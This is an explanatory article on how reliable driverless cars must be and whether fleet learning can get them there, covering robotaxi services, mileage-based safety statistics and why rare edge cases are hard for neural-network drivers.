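# Reliability and Fleet Learning in Self-Driving Cars

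## Full autonomy, reliability and the fleet-learning argument

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving, using cameras and other sensors. People often use the term for both private cars that stay in their lane while the owner watches the road and taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Several companies now run these driverless taxis, known as robotaxis, as a public service in parts of the United States, China and a few other countries.

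A car with nobody ready to take over must handle ordinary traffic, which is the easier part, and situations so rare that its makers may never have seen them. Many engineers consider handling these rare situations the hardest requirement of all. A common reply is that the whole fleet learns from each failure, because when one car fails, a software update corrects every car. Whether this is right depends on several separate claims, which need some background first.

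### Assisted and driverless driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and most companies and regulators use its scale. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver, who must watch the road the whole time and correct the car's mistakes. At Level 4 an automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving, needs no such watcher. If it cannot go on, it has to bring the car to a safe state by itself. It does this only within set limits. Level 5 removes the limits: the system drives wherever and whenever a competent human could. Today's robotaxis are Level 4, and nobody runs a Level 5 service. (Level 3, where the car drives but may call the human back, plays little part in the robotaxi business.)

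Full autonomy here means driving without a human in or near the car whom the company expects to take over. Robotaxi companies have remote assistance staff who suggest or decide what a stuck car should do, but they are not on standby to brake.

Owners who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving software must supervise it, while the company's robotaxis run without a supervising driver in most of the cities where they operate. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, Tesla expects it may let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones its robotaxis already serve.

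Such zones are one part of an operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and times in which a system is approved to drive itself. A driverless car's performance figures apply only within its domain. If a company keeps its cars out of snow, it will record no failures in snow, but its record can't be used to predict how the cars would perform there.

### Doing a manoeuvre and doing it reliably

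One successful run shows that a car can make a difficult turn, but measuring the system's reliability takes a great many runs. Reliability is how rarely the system fails, stated as failures per mile or miles per failure.

In a 2023 blog post, *The Waymo Driver's Rapid Learning Curve*, the robotaxi company Waymo wrote that its cars met an active police car, fire engine or ambulance about once every 100 miles. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet now adds around 50 million driverless miles a quarter, which would mean 500,000 encounters a quarter if the 2023 rate still holds. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars respond correctly 999 times in 1,000. Someone who watched 100 encounters would have about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes, and could conclude that the cars had mastered the task. The fleet would still make 500 mistakes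 a quarter, or between five and six a day, and even a tenfold improvement would leave 50 a quarter.

A supervising driver would correct many of those mistakes with a touch on the brake, and nobody else would hear of them. In an empty car, nobody is there to step in. A system that seems nearly finished at Level 2 may therefore be a long way from Level 4, because the driver has been correcting its mistakes.

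Mistakes also come in groups. A failure type is a class of situations that the same software mishandles for the same reason, such as every junction where a dead traffic light confuses it. Many failure types begin with an edge case, a situation that is rare in or missing from the data engineers used to train and test the system. The San Francisco mayor's office now holds that robotaxis do well in ordinary conditions and falter in unusual ones, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. This is consistent with Waymo's own safety data, which El Español puts at 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas, because a car that freezes in the middle of a junction may hold up an ambulance without hurting anyone.

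### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It serves 15 US cities with more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo, though the company itself counts 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week, a figure the company reported earlier in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The California regulator's records make that total believable. They show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

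Tesla is growing fast from a much smaller base. By 12 November it offered rides around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida: Austin, San Antonio, Houston, Fort Worth, Dallas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (Amar Ujala, 2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety driver still rides in every car. Some of the fleet are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, which began public rides in Austin in September. *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that they started in Dallas on 19 November.

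Distance driven gives a better idea of a fleet's experience than the number of registered cars, since a registered car may not be carrying riders. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) found 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on the Texas register of driverless vehicles in mid-November. But Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about four days.

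Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller service with a purpose-built vehicle that also lacks a steering wheel. It has given the public free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami. In the summer of 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, exempted Zoox from several vehicle standards, which allowed it to charge for rides in Las Vegas from August, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026). The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

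In China, the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of the year, or nearly 250,000 a week. By October the service had reached 30 cities, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, including places such as London where it is only testing.

All of these services exclude a good deal of ordinary driving. Waymo's cars keep to areas the company has mapped in advance. Waymo opened freeway rides in 2025 and expanded them to five areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), but suspended them all in November 2026 after California banned its cars from state freeways, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Tesla's zones cover only parts of cities, and its robotaxis mostly avoid highways and the more complicated districts. Weather further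 limits where the cars operate. Both companies have concentrated on the southern states, Waymo goes no further north than Denver, and rain and flooding can still cause the cars trouble, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

### "They all learn it"

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made the best-known version of the fleet-learning claim in October 2015, at an event for Autopilot, the company's new driver-assistance system. A reporter asked how Autopilot differed from other carmakers' systems. Musk replied, "When one car learns something, they all learn it," according to *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015). He added that each driver using Autopilot became an expert trainer for it.

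Fehrenbacher describes a less direct process than the slogan suggests. Each new Tesla had a camera, a radar, 12 other sensors and a permanent wireless connection, and the cars sent driving data to Tesla's servers. Tesla used the data to train its algorithms, tested the result and built it into a later software release, so individual cars did not learn on the road. Fehrenbacher notes that Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, worked in a similar way.

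Musk was also talking about assisted driving. When an Autopilot user grabbed the wheel, it hinted to Tesla that something had gone wrong, and how the user steered over the next few seconds suggested what the car should have done. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so a company that applies the same slogan to robotaxis has to get both pieces of information some other way.

Waymo's 2023 post makes the claim for driverless cars. It says regular software updates improve the "Waymo Driver", its automated driving system, across all its vehicles, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". Here too, the lesson reaches the other cars through engineers and a new software release. Waymo's example is very heavy fog, which had caused what the company called a temporary issue for its cars in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace district earlier that year. Waymo then tried the same scenario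 on a newer version of the software, released shortly after the event, and in its tests that version drove through without difficulty. The post does not mention how the cars did in the next real fog, or whether the incident had prompted the improvement.

Much of the claim's appeal comes from the comparison with people, and Waymo opens its post by inviting readers to imagine absorbing other drivers' experience. Human drivers learn separately. Someone who has skidded on wet leaves brakes earlier the next autumn, but the neighbours do not, and a teenager who passes the test next year will start almost from nothing. Driving lessons, road signs and traffic law pass on some of what others have learned, but not the skill itself.

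A fleet also encounters rare events far more often than any one person does. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait more than 800 years, on average, to see it. Waymo's cars, at their present mileage, would together encounter it about five times a quarter, and in principle one encounter could be enough to prepare all of them.

### The argument in six premises

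Fleet learning means using what happens to individual cars to change the software of every car in the fleet. The argument based on it is roughly that cars on the road will keep running into situations their software mishandles, and that each failure will lead to a correction that every car receives. Failures would therefore become steadily rarer as the fleet drives more miles, until the cars are reliable enough to drive without a human wherever their makers want to send them.

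The argument depends on six premises. To see what each one requires, suppose a robotaxi comes to some roadworks and drives without slowing past a worker who is holding up a stop sign on a pole.

1. Someone notices the failure. Nothing was hit, the passenger was looking at a phone, and the car's own software did not register a sign it should have obeyed. The company has to find out all the same.

2. Engineers find its cause. Perhaps the cameras never picked out the sign. Perhaps the software saw it and took it for a sign in storage, or read it correctly and gave more weight to the green light behind it. Each explanation calls for a different repair.

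3. The change removes the whole failure type. It has to work for signs at night, signs that a truck half hides, and signs that a worker holds at an angle, in every city the fleet serves. A fix for this one set of roadworks would leave the rest of the type in place.

4. The change breaks nothing else. A car that has become readier to stop for signs on poles might now stop in fast traffic for a man advertising pizza. Engineers call an error of this sort, which an update introduces into behaviour that was correct before, a regression.

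5. The change reaches every car before many repeats. Until it does, thousands of other cars are driving past other workers with the same flaw.

6. The failure types that remain are few enough for removal one by one to matter. If the sign was one of 50 such flaws, removing it is real progress. If it was one of 100,000, each about as rare as the next, the passenger in the next car is hardly any safer.

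The consequences depend on which premise is false. If nobody notices that the car missed the sign, or if engineers misidentify the reason, the flaw stays in every car. If the repair is too narrow, the fleet will fail again at the next roadworks, and if it causes a regression, it replaces one danger with another. If the repair is late, the only harm comes from repeats in the meantime, though a single repeat could kill someone. The sixth premise is different because it can be false while the other five are true. Every repair would then work as intended, but the overall failure rate would barely change.

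## How rarely a driverless car may fail, and what it takes to show it

Most proposals for how reliable a driverless car should be start from the record of human drivers, who cause many deaths in total but very few per mile. The *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts American road deaths in 2025 at about 36,640, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles of driving. That is one death in about 91 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to cover that distance.

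The newest figure, for the first half of 2026, is lower still at 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. But the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second, so the full-year figure is a better baseline. Less serious events are far more common, and NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) gives the latest counts of them, for 2024.

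| Event | Per 100 million miles | Average distance between events | Reliability per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (2025) | 1.10 | 91 million miles | 99.9999989% |
| Injury (2024) | 74 | 1.4 million miles | 99.999926% |
| Police-reported crash (2024) | 188 | 530,000 miles | 99.99981% |

Engineers often describe reliability by counting the nines in a figure like those in the last column. Each additional nine means ten times fewer failures, so a system at 99% fails once in 100 attempts and one at 99.9% fails once in 1,000. Per mile, human driving has almost eight nines for deaths and about six for injuries and crashes. The count depends on the distance used. Over a ten-mile trip, every row has one fewer nine because the chance of a failure is about ten times as high.

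These baselines are less exact than they look, because they depend on what is counted and where. The national crash rate counts a collision between two cars once, although both drivers were in it. According to the National Safety Council (NSC), 10.9 million drivers were in those police-reported crashes, so an average driver is in one about every 300,000 miles. A robotaxi company that counts every crash involving its cars should compare itself with that figure, because it will look unfairly bad against the national rate of one crash per 530,000 miles. The NSC also counts 4.9 million people who needed medical attention after crashes in 2024, twice as many as NHTSA counts as injured. Death rates also vary by state, and in 2025 they ranged from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico.

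### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each additional nine takes the same work. Tesla gained two or three in those five years. Karpathy had taken a flawless demonstration ride with Waymo in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

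Suppose a demonstration is a ten-mile drive that goes wrong one time in ten, or once in 100 miles. Reaching one failure in 91 million miles would require almost six more nines, or ten to fifteen years at Tesla's pace. Most failures kill nobody, so a car could match the human death rate with fewer nines, but the example gives an idea of how much a car that demonstrates well must still improve before it can drive without a human at the wheel.

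Each added nine of reliability prevents fewer failures than the last but takes no less work. Going from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures in every 100 drives, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine in every 1,000. Engineers deal with the common failures first, and those that remain are rarer, have less in common, and take longer to find. A car that fails once every 100 miles gives engineers 100 failures to study in 10,000 miles, but once it fails only every 10,000 miles, they need a million miles to collect as many. If the fleet also grows a hundredfold, they will see failures as often as before, which is one way the work needed for each nine could stay constant.

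Karpathy offered "the same amount of work" as a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and he was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained. Patel suggested that much of the past decade had gone into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models have from the start. If so, later nines might take less work. Karpathy doubted that these models start with that much, since they still have many gaps.

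Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, had given a much larger figure in January 2016. Carmakers were then measuring reliability in millions of miles, and Pratt said full autonomy needed "trillion-mile reliability", according to Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES* (2016). The number comes from the distance all Toyotas travel in a year. The company sells about 10 million vehicles a year, and each lasts about ten years and covers about 10,000 miles a year, which makes roughly a trillion miles. Even if only a tiny share of those miles is difficult, that is still a great deal of difficult driving.

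A limit of one death per trillion miles would be extraordinarily strict, because American drivers would cause about 11,000 deaths over the same distance. Pratt's reasoning works better as an argument that a mistake too rare for a test fleet to encounter will happen regularly once 100 million cars can make it. Pratt told Quartz that the most important problem was reliability, above all in hard conditions such as snow or with a bad sensor.

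### How many miles would prove it

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. In the simplest case, nobody dies during the test. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. For a very small F, this is almost exactly e^(−Fn).

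Now suppose the cars are really no safer than human drivers. They might still complete a short test without killing anyone, by luck. The test has to be long enough to make such luck unlikely, and at 95% confidence this means that cars as dangerous as human drivers would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, gives:

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

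For 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is very close to 3. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which makes F equal to 0.0000000109 and n about 275 million miles. The fleet therefore has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths without causing one. It would need about 64 million miles for 50% confidence and 422 million for 99%. A single death during the test raises the 95% figure to about 435 million.

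In 2016, driving 275 million miles seemed out of reach. Google's project had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in six years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Waymo's fleet, at about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, now covers it in less than 17 months.

Passing this test would show only that the cars are probably no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that they are safer by a given amount takes far more driving, because chance has a large effect on small counts. The number of deaths in a given distance typically varies by about the square root of the average, so a fleet that averages 100 deaths over some distance could easily have 85 or 115. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about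 99, a gap just large enough to distinguish from chance. Over 1 billion miles, the counts would be about 11 and 9, which are too close to support a conclusion.

The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of harm, all at 95% confidence. The times in brackets are for a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
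|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (17 months) | 3.9 million miles (1 week) | 1.6 million miles (3 days) |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (44 years) | 125 million miles (8 months) | 51 million miles (3 months) |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles (57 years) | 161 million miles (10 months) | 65 million miles (4 months) |

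In the last row, a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test. With only 5 billion miles of driving, its chance would fall to 50%. Smaller improvements take far more driving to show. A fleet would need 215 billion miles to show a 5% reduction in deaths, but only between 1 and 2 billion to show that it had halved the death rate.

Kalra and Paddock call even these distances optimistic, because the calculations assume that the human rate is fixed and known. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The death rate also changes over time. According to NHTSA, it rose from 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.10 by 2025. Waymo's fleet would need 57 years to detect a difference as large as that 20% fall, which took four years.

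### Objections to the calculation

The website Driverless Future published a critique of the RAND method. Its main objection is that the rates of minor and fatal crashes are correlated. A car that is much better than people at avoiding dents and broken bones is probably also better at avoiding deaths, so crash and injury figures, which are available within months, already provide some evidence about the death rate.

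This is reasonable, but it does not give a number. About one in every 170 crashes that police record in the United States is fatal, and that ratio reflects the ways people fail. Drunk driving accounted for 30% of deaths in 2024, according to NHTSA. Software cannot be drunk, but it makes mistakes that people would not, so its ratio could be better or worse. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, leave open how accurately less severe crashes will predict deaths. They add that a single faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that no earlier trend had predicted.

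Driverless Future also objects to counting miles. Interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only 12% of the fatal crashes, so a company could accumulate many of its miles on easy roads. Hours of driving, or the number of junctions crossed, might be a fairer measure. The same formula would apply, with junctions in place of miles.

Another objection is that the formula assumes a constant failure rate. After one crash, a company can correct the fault in every car or ground the whole fleet, which the maker of a faulty bicycle can't do. If this fleet-learning argument holds, a fleet's past record will make its present software look less reliable than it is. But that record then describes software the cars no longer run, so it is weaker evidence about the new version.

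In December 2025 Philip Koopman, the engineer mentioned above, wrote on a mailing list for safety specialists that the RAND paper was dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither its questions nor its arithmetic was out of date. Ladkin added that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years before the RAND paper, and that Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts from a prior estimate of how safe the cars are, would give similar answers. A very confident prior would shorten the test, but the company would then have to justify its confidence some other way.

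The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kalra and Paddock claimed only that test driving alone cannot prove a car safe before its release. They recommended adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and limited pilot services, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### How safe is safe enough

These calculations assume that the average human driver is the right standard. Its supporters argue that any reduction in harm is worth having. In 2017 a German government ethics commission made it a condition of licensing that automated cars be expected to do less harm than human drivers, which specialists call a positive risk balance. A report by Kalra and a colleague that year popularised the idea of releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, because people die during the wait for cars that are closer to perfect. If driverless cars did all the driving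 in the United States, a 10% improvement would save about 3,700 lives a year.

In a speech reproduced in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Pratt asked whether Americans would accept 35,000 deaths a year caused by machines, or even half as many, and doubted that they would accept cars only as safe as human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite 2018 research by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Waymo sells hundreds of thousands of rides a week, which suggests that people accept a lower standard in practice, although the pedestrians around those cars have not chosen to take part.

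A company needs far more evidence to meet a stricter safety standard. Showing that its cars are five times as safe as the 2025 average would take about 1.4 billion miles without a failure, or nearly seven years at Waymo's pace. Showing that they are a hundred times as safe would take 27 billion failure-free miles, or about 136 years.

Even the modest bar requires a fair comparison with human drivers, which Koopman and Widen show is hard to make. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate of the safest. A new robotaxi in good weather is also compared with a human average that includes snow, drunk drivers and 12-year-old cars. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers only because of automatic emergency braking, even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same car.

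Koopman thinks a low average death rate isn't enough to make driverless cars acceptable. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a hypothetical example in which they cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Few people would accept that. Courts wouldn't either, because they judge each case individually, and a driver with 40 clean years gets no allowance for one drunken crash.

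On this view, a driverless car should also avoid the mistakes that a competent, careful human would avoid, whoever is legally to blame. If another driver runs a red light and the robotaxi has time to stop but doesn't, Koopman counts that as a failure.

The obvious objection is that a city chooses more deaths if it keeps out cars that would save 30,000 lives because they would take 10,000. Koopman answers that the example is deliberately extreme, and that nobody should hold the cars back for being imperfect once they are about as good as a careful human in each respect. The conflict between saving the most lives and meeting this standard is probably smaller in practice, because a repeated blunder gives engineers a definite fault to look for. Fleet learning ought to remove such blunders first, so if a fleet keeps making one after its engineers know about it, that is evidence against the argument.

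Before a service opens, though, the company has no large record of averages or blunders. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, such as ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics, and UL 4600, which covers autonomous products. A company that follows them can choose its own technology, but it must search for hazards systematically and reduce the risks it finds. Carmakers can sell cars in the United States without following these standards, and companies commonly object that they stifle innovation. Following them is good evidence of careful engineering, but no one can convert that evidence into a number of failures per mile.

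American regulators use a different test, the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, this leads to a recall when somebody can identify a specific defect, such as robotaxis driving into flood water. The test does little about a car that crashes more than others for no obvious reason. Koopman gives the example of software that drives as well as an average 18-year-old. It might have no specific defect to justify a recall, yet it would make a city's roads more dangerous if it replaced most of the older drivers.

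Koopman wants the cars to meet all of these standards at once, and also not to increase total road deaths, which per-mile figures don't measure. Cheap robotaxis could draw people away from buses and trains, which are safer, and increase total driving. Deaths could then rise even as each mile became safer.

### Other candidates for the main obstacle

Cost was one of several obstacles besides the nines that Karpathy named in the interview with Patel. Karpathy, who admitted to having no inside knowledge, argued that Waymo had so few cars because they lost money once the company had paid for the vehicles and the staff who help them remotely. Waymo now runs more than 4,000 cars, but that doesn't show whether they make a profit. Better reliability would lower staffing costs, since cars that rarely get stuck need less help. But extra sensors, which may make a car more reliable, also make it more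 expensive.

Some legal obstacles have little to do with how well the cars drive. Koopman and Widen point out that federal vehicle standards include test procedures that assume a driver's seat and a steering wheel. Zoox therefore needed an exemption for a vehicle with no steering wheel.

Fewer crashes mean less to pay in damages, but someone still has to decide who pays. Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its software drives in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. They think ordinary negligence claims would be quicker and cheaper for victims than product-liability suits. Kalra and Paddock expected the cars' safety to be uncertain at first, and proposed that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability during pilot services.

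Koopman thinks public trust depends more on reliability than the companies tend to assume. An early 2025 survey cited by Koopman found that most people were afraid of self-driving cars. The industry expects education and familiarity to change their minds, but Koopman thinks the fear has more to do with what the cars do, such as blocking fire engines or passing stopped school buses, and that people will judge the cars by such incidents whatever the injury statistics show. Some opponents are worried about jobs, however, and more reliable robotaxis would give taxi drivers more reason to worry.

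## Why rare situations are hard for a learned driver

Rare failures are hard to remove largely because of how modern automated driving systems learn to drive. Instead of writing a rule for every situation, engineers train a neural network on recordings of driving. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the simplest method, imitation learning, the network takes in the camera images from one moment of a recorded drive and produces a path for the next few seconds. A training program measures how far this path is from the one the human driver took, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After enough adjustments, the network's paths are close to the human ones on recordings like those in the training data.

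Older systems used separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path around them. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that the industry is increasingly moving to end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor readings into the car's motion. The paper describes these systems as fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few examples to copy and the right action depends on cause and effect.

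A recording shows what a driver did but not why. If a driver changes lanes at some roadworks, the reason might be the cones, the warning sign or the hole in the road. When all three always appear together, a network that reacts only to the cones will match the recordings perfectly. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) found shortcuts of this kind in tests on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A system called PlanT 2.0 scored 100 out of 100 at a familiar construction site and 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. PlanT 2.0 gets the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor vision did not cause the failure. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone might.

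### Damp roads, floods and hand-held signs

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman pictures training data as clusters of points. Suppose the recordings cover many dry days and many rainy ones. A road still damp after rain lies between the two clusters, and the software may treat it as completely dry or completely wet when the right speed is somewhere in between. More recordings of damp roads would probably help. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the data gives the software no basis for a response.

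The hardest edge cases to anticipate may consist entirely of ordinary things. Koopman's example has a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

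A road worker holding a stop sign differs from a pedestrian standing beside a fixed one in whether the pole is attached to the ground, which may show in only a few pixels of a camera image. Other clues help, but none is reliable. The worker should be wearing a high-visibility jacket but might not be, the roadworks may be around a corner, and the car's map may be out of date. A network could train on thousands of poles, pedestrians and stop signs without seeing a single example in which the foot of the pole determines what the car should do.

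Such combinations multiply quickly. Twenty features that are each present or absent can combine in about a million ways, and thirty in about a billion. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality, where each feature is one dimension. No fleet can record every combination, so the network has to generalise from those the fleet has recorded.

A situation that is common on the road can still be an edge case if it is rare in the training data. Koopman's team tested a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction sites. Koopman argues that by this standard, almost every mistake not caused by broken equipment involves an edge case, so a company that blames an edge case has not explained much.

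### The curse of rarity

Dangerous events are so rare that most new driving data contains none, which limits how much collecting more data can help. Koopman compares them to lottery prizes. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are one in 292 million, so someone who studied a million tickets would probably find no grand prize and could conclude that the game never pays one. A mile of driving is about as likely to include a fatal crash as three tickets are to include a grand prize.

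Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), show that rarity also makes it harder to learn from the dangerous examples a company does have. Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of n examples and calculates, for each one, how far and in which direction every parameter should move. This is the example's gradient. The program then moves the parameters according to the average:

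estimated gradient = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

Here Y₁ is the gradient from the first example, and so on. A batch is a sample of all possible driving, so the estimate has some random error. The variance of the estimate, which is the average squared error, measures how noisy it is.

Let p be the share of examples that are dangerous. Liu and Feng write p as 10⁻ʳ and call r the rarity, so one example in a million means r = 6. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing, on average, to the lesson the network needs. Some push a parameter up, others push it down, and over all driving the pushes cancel. The program would then get the same gradient on average if it counted every ordinary example as zero, but with much less noise:

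variance with all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance with ordinary examples counted as zero

In the proof, E is an average over all driving, Y is the gradient from a single example, μ is the true gradient, and p is the fraction of examples that are dangerous. I is 1 for a dangerous example and 0 for an ordinary one. The variance for a single example is E[Y²] − μ² if all examples count and E[Y²I] − μ² if only dangerous ones do. Liu and Feng also assume that gradients from dangerous examples are about as large as the rest, which makes E[Y²I] equal to p × E[Y²]. Since p is less than 1, p × E[Y²] − μ² cannot be more than p × (E[Y²] − μ²). The variance from dangerous examples alone is therefore at most p times the full variance, and dividing by p gives the result.

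Suppose, as a simplification, that every training example pushes one parameter up or down by exactly 1. Ordinary examples push either way at random, and the one dangerous example in a million always pushes up. The random pushes rarely cancel exactly. They typically leave a net push of about the square root of their number, so a million ordinary examples leave about 1,000, compared with 1 from the dangerous example.

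| Examples | Dangerous ones | Their combined push | Typical random push from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

It takes a trillion examples for the useful signal to become as large as the noise. If the ordinary examples were removed, the first dangerous one would be enough to show the right direction. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because if dangerous events become ten times rarer, the number of examples needed in this simplified case rises a hundredfold, to 100 trillion.

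One in a million is a realistic figure, close to human drivers' rate of reported crashes per mile. Liu and Feng found that in perception, the part of the software that recognises objects, common examples can outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one. The usual methods for rebalancing such data work for ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

The theorem describes real training less precisely. Ordinary examples produce smaller gradients once the network handles them well, so the noise falls over time, and Liu and Feng accept that their assumptions fit best at the beginning of training. The network also learns much from ordinary driving that is useful in an emergency, such as where the road is. The millionfold figure is therefore best read as illustrating the problem, not measuring any company's losses.

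Engineers often blame the difficulty on a "heavy tail", meaning a great many kinds of situations that are each very rare but together common enough to matter. Liu and Feng think the difficulty doesn't require a heavy tail, since even a single kind of dangerous event would be hard to learn if it were rare enough. A heavy tail adds to the difficulty because each kind of situation may need its own examples.

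The theorem suggests training mostly on dangerous examples, but someone has to find them first. Crash recordings are not enough, as Liu and Feng (2022) explain in an earlier, longer version of the paper. A near miss is just as useful because it shows an action that worked, and even a crash recording may contain nothing informative until the last few seconds. Waymo has published about 12 hours of difficult driving scenes for researchers, and *WOD-E2E* (Waymo, 2025) describes them as situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If the percentage refers to driving time, collecting these scenes took at least 40,000 hours on the road. Even so, a situation that occurs 0.03% of the time is 300 times as common as one that occurs one time in a million.

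### Confident and wrong

A neural network produces an answer for every scene, including scenes unlike anything in its training data. For example, a network that sorts road surfaces into dry and wet gives each option a score, and the two scores add up to 100%. Training raises the score of the right answer on recorded dry and wet roads. The data contains no icy roads, so training does nothing to prevent a high score on ice. On an icy road, the network might give "dry" a score of 98% only because the image has more in common with the dry examples than with the wet ones, but the rest of the software may treat that score as near certainty that the road is dry.

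Koopman considers this overconfidence typical of machine learning, and thinks the problem of getting a car to detect it is far from solved. A car can slow down, stop or ask a human for help only if its software detects that something is wrong.

The main *Fail2Drive* experiment tested seven learned driving systems on situations they had not encountered in training. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one contained an unfamiliar change, such as a new kind of obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian. On the changed routes, the share completed successfully fell by an average of 22.8%. SimLingo, one of the better systems, dropped from 79% to 55%.

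The worst results came from scenes that called for an unfamiliar action, such as stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road. The four strongest systems tended to keep following the lane. One of them, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed. When the researchers put up a wall, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, all four systems' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. TransFuser++ failed even though it has lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and so isn't affected by a printed image. SimLingo, which can describe its decisions in words, hit people walking along the road in 87% of tests, and often reported following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

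The same four systems, however, lost only about 7% of their score when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. They did better with deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than with pigs and crocodiles.

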